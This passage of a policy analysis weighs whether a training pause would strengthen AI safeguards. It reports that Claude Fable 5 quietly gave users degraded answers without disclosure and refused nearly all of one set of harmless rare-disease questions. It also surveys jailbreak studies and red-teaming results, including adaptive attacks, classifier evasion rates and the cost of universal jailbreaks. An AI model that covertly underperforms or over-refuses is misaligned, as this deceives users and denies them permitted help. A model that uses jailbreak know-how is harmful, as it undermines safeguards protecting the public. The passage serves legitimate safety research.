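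Some verified users may have bad intentions. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* says that Anthropic recently flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. A scientist with a university post would pass most identity checks, so the case suggests that credentials are weak evidence of intent. However, it rests on Anthropic's interpretation of what the scientists were doing. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* describes the finding more cautiously, as examples where the systems could have been used towards weapons development, and notes that it met some scepticism. Legitimate research on pathogens can look alarming from outside, and verification was supposed to resolve that ambiguity.

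A user whom one company rejects can go to a less careful one, or avoid identity checks altogether by using an open-weight model. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who do this. If they are right, a company that checks its customers thoroughly might slow defenders down more than attackers, at least for tasks that open-weight models can handle.

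### What a freeze adds

Identity checks depend little on which model they guard. A company that has verified a hospital's security team doesn't have to start again when it releases a new model, and all three of Anthropic's tiers will include future models. Identity checks probably carry over to new models better than any other safeguard, though they may not carry over fully in the top tier, since the Glasswing members' automatic approval covers only the models they already use. OpenAI went from a pilot to 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces between February and September 2026 while releasing several new models. Because identity checks carry over so well, a freeze should help them less than it helps classifiers or patching.

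A freeze could still help with enrolment. Many of the organisations that need protection lack the staff or money to use the tools once approved. This is a bigger obstacle than processing time, since Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days and says that Red Team reviews may take a few weeks. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in credit for its own products to help water systems, local governments, community banks and similar defenders, and wants them to use it within six months. A longer gap before the next model would let more of these organisations enrol before the default safeguards tightened again.

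A freeze would also give enrolled defenders more time to fix the vulnerabilities that the models find. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total are critical or high severity, and developers have released over 9,300 patches. These figures come from only 33 reports, so the real backlog is probably larger. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Each patch reduces what a criminal could do with a jailbroken model, so patching during a freeze would make the same jailbreak less harmful even if nobody improved the safeguards. This benefit depends more on how much gets patched than on how many users are verified.

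The wording of the pause would matter too. GPT-6 Cyber is better than OpenAI's flagship at most cyber tasks, so a ban on models more capable than today's best could stop OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-6 Cyber. Verified defenders would then lose a source of better tools. If the pause exempted specialized cyber models because only vetted customers could use them, those models would keep getting more capable, and a stolen account would become more valuable to an attacker.

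A pause would also give companies time to agree on common standards, since their rules now differ. Anthropic excludes individuals from its Red Team tier, while OpenAI's May rules allowed individuals to use its most permissive models if they secured their accounts. Companies could agree on what evidence each tier requires and tell one another about the users they ban. Sharing bans would make it harder for banned users to switch providers, but a researcher banned by mistake might lose access everywhere, so the scheme would need a way to appeal. Companies could negotiate all of this without a freeze, but they may find it easier when nobody is about to launch a stronger model.

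### Identity checks in law

Some governments already require identity checks, though few of the rules resemble the companies' tiers. Since January 2023, China has required providers of AI services that generate text, images or audio to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number. The check ties an account to a person, which makes bans and prosecutions easier, but it doesn't show what the person is qualified to do.

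The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud-computing companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal covers people who rent computing power, so it would do little to stop someone from misusing a finished model through a chat service. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks. Its accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists restricting access to vetted users as one possible measure.

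The US government helps vet access to Anthropic's top tier, and its June order on Fable 5 required a nationality check that Anthropic could not perform. If companies were legally required to collect this information in advance, governments could enforce such orders without shutting the model down for everyone. But companies would also have to hold and protect identity documents for many more people, most of them harmless.

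Legislators could write such a duty before a pause begins, and they might not have time to finish it during a short one. The Commerce Department took three years to turn an executive order of January 2021 into a draft rule. A pause of a year or two would be more useful if governments had a text ready when it began.

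## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: new safeguards around the same model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, because obeying a US government order required checking users' nationality, which Anthropic had no way to do. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, and Anthropic revised the safeguards again in August. The underlying model stayed the same, so this is the closest real case to hardening safeguards during a freeze. It isn't a clean test, because Anthropic kept releasing other models.

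### What Anthropic launched

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. At launch, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a few trusted partners. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5. Anthropic expected people to try, since criminals could make money from such a model.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore a rough measure of what a complete jailbreak would give an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports how both did on several tests:

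| Test | Task | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw that at least crashes fully patched software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known browser crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 is only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, but about ten times as likely to build a working exploit in the Firefox test. That test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so the exploits might not work on a real user's computer. Still, a jailbreak that only gets Fable 5 to find flaws gives an attacker much less than one that gets it to write exploits, and this difference was central to the dispute in June.

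Anthropic built Fable 5's cyber safeguards on the probe-and-classifier design from its January paper and trained them mainly on long agentic tasks. On a separate exploit-building test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. This is strong coverage of undisguised requests but little evidence of how well the safeguards handle jailbreaks, and the model could do a fair amount of work before they stepped in.

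In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cyber misuse by moving people from other teams. It still released the model with classifiers that it knew were too broad, and later explained that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is direct evidence that launch dates limit the time for safeguard work, a premise otherwise supported mostly by reasoning about companies' incentives. But Anthropic dealt with the shortage of time by blocking too much, which hurt legitimate users. Its explanation isn't evidence that the rush let more harmful requests through.

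The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "(sometimes comically) broad". *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports an independent test in which the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases. Anthropic's design is supposed to pass refused questions to a weaker model, but the testers, who used Anthropic's programming interface, saw no sign of this. In all 1,945 refusals across their tests, the interface listed Fable 5 as the model that had handled the question. Anthropic says only that the fallback works on "most interfaces", and where it doesn't, a user whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer.

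Anthropic had already changed one safeguard before the suspension. Fable 5 was meant to give little help to anyone building rival frontier models, and at first it did this by giving worse answers without telling users, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users objected, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the worse answers with a fallback to an Opus model.

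### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also sells Fable 5, found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted senior officials on 11 June, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The article also cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

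The next day, the Commerce Department issued an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time without specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, but its other models stayed available.

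According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

### Whether the jailbreak justified a suspension

The public knows the government's reasoning mostly second-hand. CNAS reports that officials described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

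This reasoning applies whether or not the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were dangerous. The safeguards were supposed to block that kind of use, and they had failed within days of release. Mythos 5 was behind those safeguards, so an official who didn't know how much further the technique could go had some reason to assume the worst.

In its defence, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken model. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. By that measure the jailbreak provided no capability gain, and it would probably rate 0, the lowest level, on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. The company called the request a borderline case of the kind its safety margin blocks as a precaution.

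Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the standard applied to everyone.

Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who once advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, read third-party research on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. She said the researchers asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws, and that Fable 5 refused at first but they eventually got it to write scripts that test whether a patch works. She considers this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic gave her the research, so she may not have seen everything the government saw.

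Dozens of security specialists, including Moussouris, also signed an open letter titled "Free Fable". They argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop notes that the government left OpenAI's comparable Daybreak tools alone.

A script that tests a patch can be nearly the same code as a demonstration of an exploit, because testing whether a vulnerability is fixed often means trying to exploit it. This may explain why Moussouris saw a defensive tool while officials saw the beginnings of an attack.

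The published evidence favours Anthropic's view of how severe the findings of Amazon's researchers were. It doesn't resolve the government's worry, because comparing the outputs in one report with what other models can do doesn't show how much more the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the Mythos models, but the company was judging its own product.

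CNAS recommends a process that would test this directly. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, try them on other companies' models, and grade the results before the government chose a response. The grade would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak. Possible responses would range from patching, to restricting the model to verified users, to cutting off public access.

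Any plan for a pause assumes that existing models stay available, so the government's threshold for suspension matters. In the worked example from the section on arithmetic, attackers could expect 1.4 breaks in a frozen year. If the government answered each one with a 19-day suspension, as long as Fable 5's, the model would be offline for about 27 days a year, compared with about 85 days without the freeze.

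### The new classifier

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a set of US organisations before the heavily guarded Fable 5 returned. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could reach the model, since these organisations' users, unlike Fable 5's, were vetted.

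The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure covers one technique that Anthropic already had while it trained the classifier. The result is therefore a regression test, much like OpenAI's result for the best jailbreak its automated search found against GPT-5.6. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique or for other ways to elicit the same behaviour.

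Anthropic acknowledged that the fix made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. This suggests that the fix stopped the technique partly by blocking more ordinary requests that resemble it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Within days of the return, some reported that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions. Anthropic replied that it would try to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests in the following weeks.

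CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong", but it published no CAISI test results with this summary. If the summary is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, which fits Anthropic's view that one narrow jailbreak is weak evidence about a system as a whole.

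Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. He reportedly wrote to the company that it had agreed to look for security risks in its models proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have a team monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises partly as a way to avoid further release delays. They would also be useful in a pause, since government testers could keep probing the same model after its launch.

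The fix took under three weeks, including the review of the evidence, the negotiations and CAISI's testing, so training the classifier must have taken less. But conditions were unusually good for the defenders. Anthropic had one specific technique to block and the government's help in blocking it, and its flagship product was suspended, which gave it a strong reason to hurry. With Fable 5 offline, attackers couldn't use the technique or look for new ones. In a training pause, the model would stay online, and anyone who had the technique could keep using it while the developer worked on the patch.

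### Other jailbreak claims

In addition to Amazon's claim, CyberScoop reports that another cybersecurity researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release, and CNAS reports that researchers at several companies did so. These claims have not been publicly verified. Anthropic replied on 12 June that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings with no capability gain specific to Mythos.

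Anthropic's description may also fit the 11 known jailbreaks that Hall reported as working on Fable 5, because a count of working jailbreaks doesn't measure how harmful the answers were.

The most serious known result came from UK AISI's testing before launch. CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Three days after launch, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered AISI's too narrow to count. Even so, a jailbreak that works over long agent tasks is more worrying than one limited to a single exchange, because real cyberattacks take many steps.

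Anthropic said in the same statement that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The formula from software testing suggests that new jailbreaks were still likely to appear quickly. If testers had put in 3,000 hours, K is 1 and the public is as good as the testers at finding jailbreaks, the public has an even chance of finding a new one in its first 3,000 hours. A thousand people trying for an hour a day would reach that total in three days. The average member of the public is a much worse tester than AISI's staff, but a model with hundreds of millions of users attracts far more than a thousand people who want to try.

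By 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though it had said somebody would probably find one eventually. Outside researchers could then report claims through its HackerOne channel, but Anthropic would still decide whether a claim was serious.

### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic meant it to help people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and doctors asking about clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

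Anthropic kept these blocks because beneficial and dangerous work can look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. As with cyber requests, more retraining won't remove this ambiguity.

The 85% figure measures convenience for users, not resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and professional research content, but it published no before-and-after results for jailbreaks. The classifier could therefore be easier to get past because it blocks less, or just as robust because it distinguishes the categories better. Repeating the rare-disease test on the updated model would independently check the reduction in false positives, but not robustness.

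Anthropic did this work without halting other development. By August, it was sending flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, which had handled them in June. Anthropic didn't need a pause to move staff to safeguards, since it had doubled its cyber safeguards staff before the launch by moving people between teams. It might still have finished sooner if a pause had freed some of the people working on new models.

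### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, which supports the idea that classifiers carry over well from one model to the next.

The cyber safeguards had to change more. On the Firefox test, the unrestricted version of Fable 5.1 built working exploits in 98.0% of attempts, up from 88.4%, and Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model is more capable. Even so, its safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though more than Opus 5's.

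Fable 5.1 also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. In June, Fable 5 had done much the same for Amazon's researchers, and the government had treated that as grounds for suspension. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. So the July classifier blocked some activity that Anthropic allowed two months later on a more capable model. The June dispute was at least partly about what the model should be allowed to do, which hardening the safeguards could not have settled.

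Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of its severity scale, so the statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Other results suggest that the new release lost some of Fable 5's protection. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that automated attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. These rates cover the two kinds of attack used on all three models. The tests also covered subjects well beyond cybersecurity and biology, such as child safety and ordinary crime.

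Anthropic also found in its own tests that the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. Fable 5's special classifiers don't cover most of the subjects in the study, so the decline was probably in the model's own refusals, which depend on its training. A freeze in June would have kept Fable 5's stronger refusals in place on Anthropic's best public model. The biology classifier seems to have stayed in place through the new release without a freeze.

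## Are safeguards taking longer to break?

Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's biology safeguards but lost some of its other protections, so comparing the two models can't show whether defenders are gaining on attackers. The time it takes to find a jailbreak depends on the model, its safeguards, and the attackers' skill and tools. A new release can change all of these at once, whereas a training pause would keep only the model constant.

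In most published tests, attackers break a new model. These tests get most of the attention, but they are the least useful for judging a freeze. In a smaller number, attackers break a system again after its developer has patched it, which would happen repeatedly during a freeze. Tests in which attackers return to an unchanged system are rarer still, although they would show most directly how fast attackers learn to break a fixed target.

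### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The best-known figure comes from UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's experts attacked the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for each. The earlier model's jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time to find and the later model's more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

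AISI used expert testers both times and kept the subject and the standard for success the same. The model and its safeguards changed. AISI doesn't name the models or their developers, so the company may have changed too. The UK government announced the result as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

The 10-minute figure is also unusual. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) explains that the testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew. The 7 hours for the second model included inventing a new jailbreak, so the ratio would have been smaller if the testers had also needed to find the first attack themselves. But they presumably had more practice by the time they tested the second model, which makes its 7 hours more impressive. Davies calls expert time a "pretty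 rough" metric.

The choice of models to compare can matter as much as their dates. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects in the same model. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Comparing an old model from a company with weak safeguards to a new model from a company with strong ones could therefore show an apparent tenfold improvement, even if neither company had improved its safeguards.

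AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so more work on safeguards has so far only delayed determined experts. AISI thinks the delay is still valuable because it gives other people time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to access.

AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that strong safeguards come mostly from the effort a company puts into building and testing them. This is encouraging for a pause, because if robustness depends little on capability, a capability freeze shouldn't weaken defenses much. It also makes it somewhat more likely that the improvement OpenAI reported for Astra came from its training techniques rather than the model's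 greater capability.

AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison of this kind, and no post on its research blog up to late November 2026 announces one. The hours it needed to break the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 can't be added to the series, because those tests covered cyberattacks, not biology.

### What a jailbreak costs

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on several companies' models at about the same time. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

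They paired the combinations with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. To save money, they first screened each combination on small samples and dropped the ones that worked less than half the time.

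| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding the first, by subject, excluding biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |

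The automatic graders agreed with human judgement on 89% of a sample of 600 responses. They counted few failed jailbreaks as successes but missed about 24% of the successful ones, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros seem reliable, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are closely related to the models that scored zero.

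The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The other cost column is Timm and colleagues' estimate of what it would cost to find the first jailbreak, since an attacker needs only one. They multiply the price of a request by the number of requests needed to check a combination and by the number of combinations an attacker can expect to try before one works. They raise the estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer real chances than ten different ideas.

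When every attack fails, the calculation can only give a lower limit on the cost of breaking the safeguards. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into a cost of more than $14,200. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get this figure in all five subjects, as do Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The figure reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so a model that could withstand a million attacks would get the same result as one that would have failed within the next few hundred.

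FAR.AI's headline finding, that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, compares Grok's average of $58 with the $14,200 limit. Using the estimated cost of the first jailbreak for both, the gap is still at least 70-fold to 140-fold for Grok, depending on the subject, and at least 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and pays only for access to the models, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

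Attackers who fail with one model can try another, so the least protected widely available model limits how much stronger safeguards on other models can achieve. To address this, FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if attackers cannot reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through any known or easily discovered version of the attacks the standard lists. Models that fail lack protections that other companies already use and have described publicly, though models that pass may still be insecure.

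A pause agreement could adopt something similar as its minimum red-teaming requirement. It would help most with models that have weaker safeguards, since Claude and GPT already withstand the listed attacks. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI did that work while releasing new models, so companies that are behind may need time and money more than they need a freeze.

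A developer could also meet the standard by training its safeguards on the listed attacks, and the score would then be weak evidence of how well they resist other attacks. Timm and colleagues plan to update the list as attackers develop new methods.

### Whether newer models resist better

Timm and colleagues also ran their attacks on some older models. The attacks found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in their successors, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the test couldn't show whether the newer models had improved.

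The comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 is more informative. With expert-chosen attacks, the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older model and none for the newer one. In the other four subjects, they found about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. In its August 2026 index, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave the model that followed Grok 4.3 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its table, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. The newer model scored lower even though it was the most capable that the company had entered.

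A freeze at Grok 4.3 would have prevented those losses, but the developer would then have had to close the biology gap in the older model. A new release can evidently weaken safeguards or strengthen them. This supports AISI's view that the result depends on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were both strongest in biology. In The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave attributes this partly to every company having started with biology, and partly to a clearer line there between harmful and harmless requests. Both explanations also came up for the difference between biology and cybersecurity in GPT-5.6, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributes either.

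### Why UK AISI broke a model that FAR.AI's attacks didn't

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI broke the same model's cyber safeguards within hours. These results are compatible because the testers did different things.

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, in which every message, including follow-ups, is written before the attacker sees how the model responds. In an adaptive attack, a person or program looks at each failure, changes the attack and tries again. Timm and colleagues expected adaptive attacks to do better against the best-guarded models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. They left them out because running a separate search for every model and request would have cost too much.

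AISI's testers adapted their attacks, had inside access to OpenAI's monitor, and tried to get the model to complete long tasks with software tools. FAR.AI's attacks were ordinary chat messages, sent without inside access. Any of these differences could have helped AISI, and the two tests can't show which mattered most.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. It is also the study that found Fable 5.1 easier to attack than Fable 5. On Opus 4.8, fixed attacks succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts, while the most successful adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.5% of about 7,800. On Fable 5, the rates were 0.04% and 5.0%.

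The gap is a little misleading because one adaptive attempt can include several tries, though most successful ones needed only one or two rounds of revision. Franco also counted success on individual requests, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Almost nothing got through to Fable 5 on exploit development or ransomware, which its cyber classifiers are meant to stop. So an adaptive program isn't enough to beat good classifiers reliably. People at AISI, however, extended a jailbreak of Fable 5 to longer tasks within days.

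Automation is improving as well. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though he was giving a general impression in an interview, not reporting a measured test. AISI needed only hours on GPT-5.6, which would fit with his estimate if inside access saved a lot of time. After a decade of thinking attackers would always win, Gleave now believes defenders have the advantage in one area, preventing models from giving detailed help with harmful projects over many messages. To give such help, a model has to understand what the user wants and keep cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

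Davies was less hopeful in December 2025. He said that attackers had improved whenever defenders did, and that his field was "a long way from cracking it" where dedicated attackers are involved. He and Gleave may disagree less than it seems, because Gleave means that defenders can win with the right technology, while Davies was describing what his team could still do to companies' safeguards at the time.

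### Attacking a system that hasn't changed

Suppose a developer froze both a model and its safeguards, and attackers tried to break the safeguards again six months later. If they succeeded faster, the difference in time would measure how much they had learned. It would also show how much less protection the safeguards would give after a pause in which defenders did nothing.

The closest research to this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against either jailbreaks or prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on somebody else's behalf. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a red-teaming competition, more than 500 participants collectively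 succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of the same scenarios.

Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors that do much the same job as the classifiers around commercial models. The automated attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

The defences hadn't changed between the tests, but the difference in results doesn't cleanly measure how much attackers learned. Nasr and colleagues argue that the original tests were weak, in which case the defences were never strong. The attackers also had advantages that users of a commercial product lack. When attacking detectors, they could see how confident the system was in each decision. They also had no tight limit on computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much computing power it would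 take to break them. Most of the defences were research proposals, although one was a Google product.

The result is a good reason to distrust low attack success rates from fixed tests, but it can't show how quickly a well-tested commercial system would weaken if its developer left it alone.

Anthropic's week-long public challenge comes closer to a commercial system because the classifiers stayed the same throughout. All four full successes came in the last two days. If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. The attackers may have been learning the system, as they apparently do during the honeymoon period of new software. But participants had to get through eight questions, so most would have finished late even without learning anything general. The classifiers were also frozen for only a week.

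Longer tests of unchanged systems are hard to find. Timm and colleagues tested the older models once each. Franco came close to providing a second test when he attacked Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a newer AI model to write the attacks. But he did not also use the newer attacker on Fable 5, so he could not separate the attacker's improvement from the difference between the models, and he warns that the comparison is not clean.

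The gap has ordinary causes. Companies update their safeguards often and then retire old models, and testers get access and readers pay attention at launch. The disclosure restrictions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise may also keep some repeat tests private.

Repeated tests of the same model are also hard to compare because its standing instructions can affect how easily it breaks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests of the same attack on the same model with different standing instructions, such as whether to use a casual tone. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of these instructions made the attack more successful than the default did. A later test with different instructions could therefore find the model easier to break even if nobody had changed it or learned anything new about attacking it. Anyone repeating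 a test would need to record the instructions as well as the model's name.

### Breaking a system after a patch

A developer would probably keep patching its safeguards during a freeze, so tests of patched systems are closer to what would happen. Few such tests have been published, and their results differ. AISI's 2025 rounds of biology testing with OpenAI suggest that jailbreaks became harder to develop, while its cyber rounds on GPT-5.6 suggest little or no slowdown in developing them. Neither account gives the time for each round.

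In several other cases, including GPT-5.5's final safeguards and Anthropic's July classifier for Fable 5, no second attempt by the people who broke the first version has been published. Comparable rates do exist for Anthropic's successive classifier designs, but the company redesigned the system each time and changed the model it guarded.

| Test | What stayed the same | What changed | Result | Kind of evidence |
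|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, biology, two models | Subject, standard for success | Model, safeguards, attack | 10 minutes, then more than 7 hours | New model |
| Timm and colleagues, four companies | Attacks, requests, scoring | Model, safeguards | From 0 to 448 universal jailbreaks | New models |
| Nasr and colleagues, 12 defences | The defences | Attacks | Near zero for most, then above 90% for most | Same system attacked again |
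| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | Model, safeguards | Attackers' experience | No full success in 5 days, four in the next 2 | Same system attacked again |
| UK AISI and OpenAI, biology, 2025 | Subject | Safeguards, models, testers' experience | Harder by the end, no hours given | Mostly patched systems |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6, cyber, 2026 | Subject, model | Safeguards, testers' experience | Broken in every round, often within hours | Patched system |

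The table makes it fairly clear that the best-guarded new models take longer to break than the best-guarded models did in 2024, at least in biology, and that the worst-guarded still break quickly. The rows that bear on a freeze contain too little evidence to estimate a trend: one week of public attacks, a set of mostly experimental defences, and two series of rounds with no published times.

### How a freeze could measure this

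A freeze would allow better tests because the model would not change between them. The developer would need to keep a private copy of its old safeguards so that testers could attack the old and new versions in the same month.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team takes 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak in January. In December, an equally experienced team takes 12 hours with the current safeguards, about 1.7 times as long. If the December team also attacks the January safeguards and needs only 3 hours, attackers have become about 2.3 times faster, and the new safeguards are 4 times harder to break than the old ones. Without the 3-hour result, nobody could distinguish this case from one in which attackers had not improved and the safeguards had become only 1.7 times harder to break.

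If attackers are learning quickly, a developer has to keep improving its safeguards just to maintain the same level of protection, and pausing that work would make the safeguards easier to break. If attackers have learned little, the developer could slow down with less risk.

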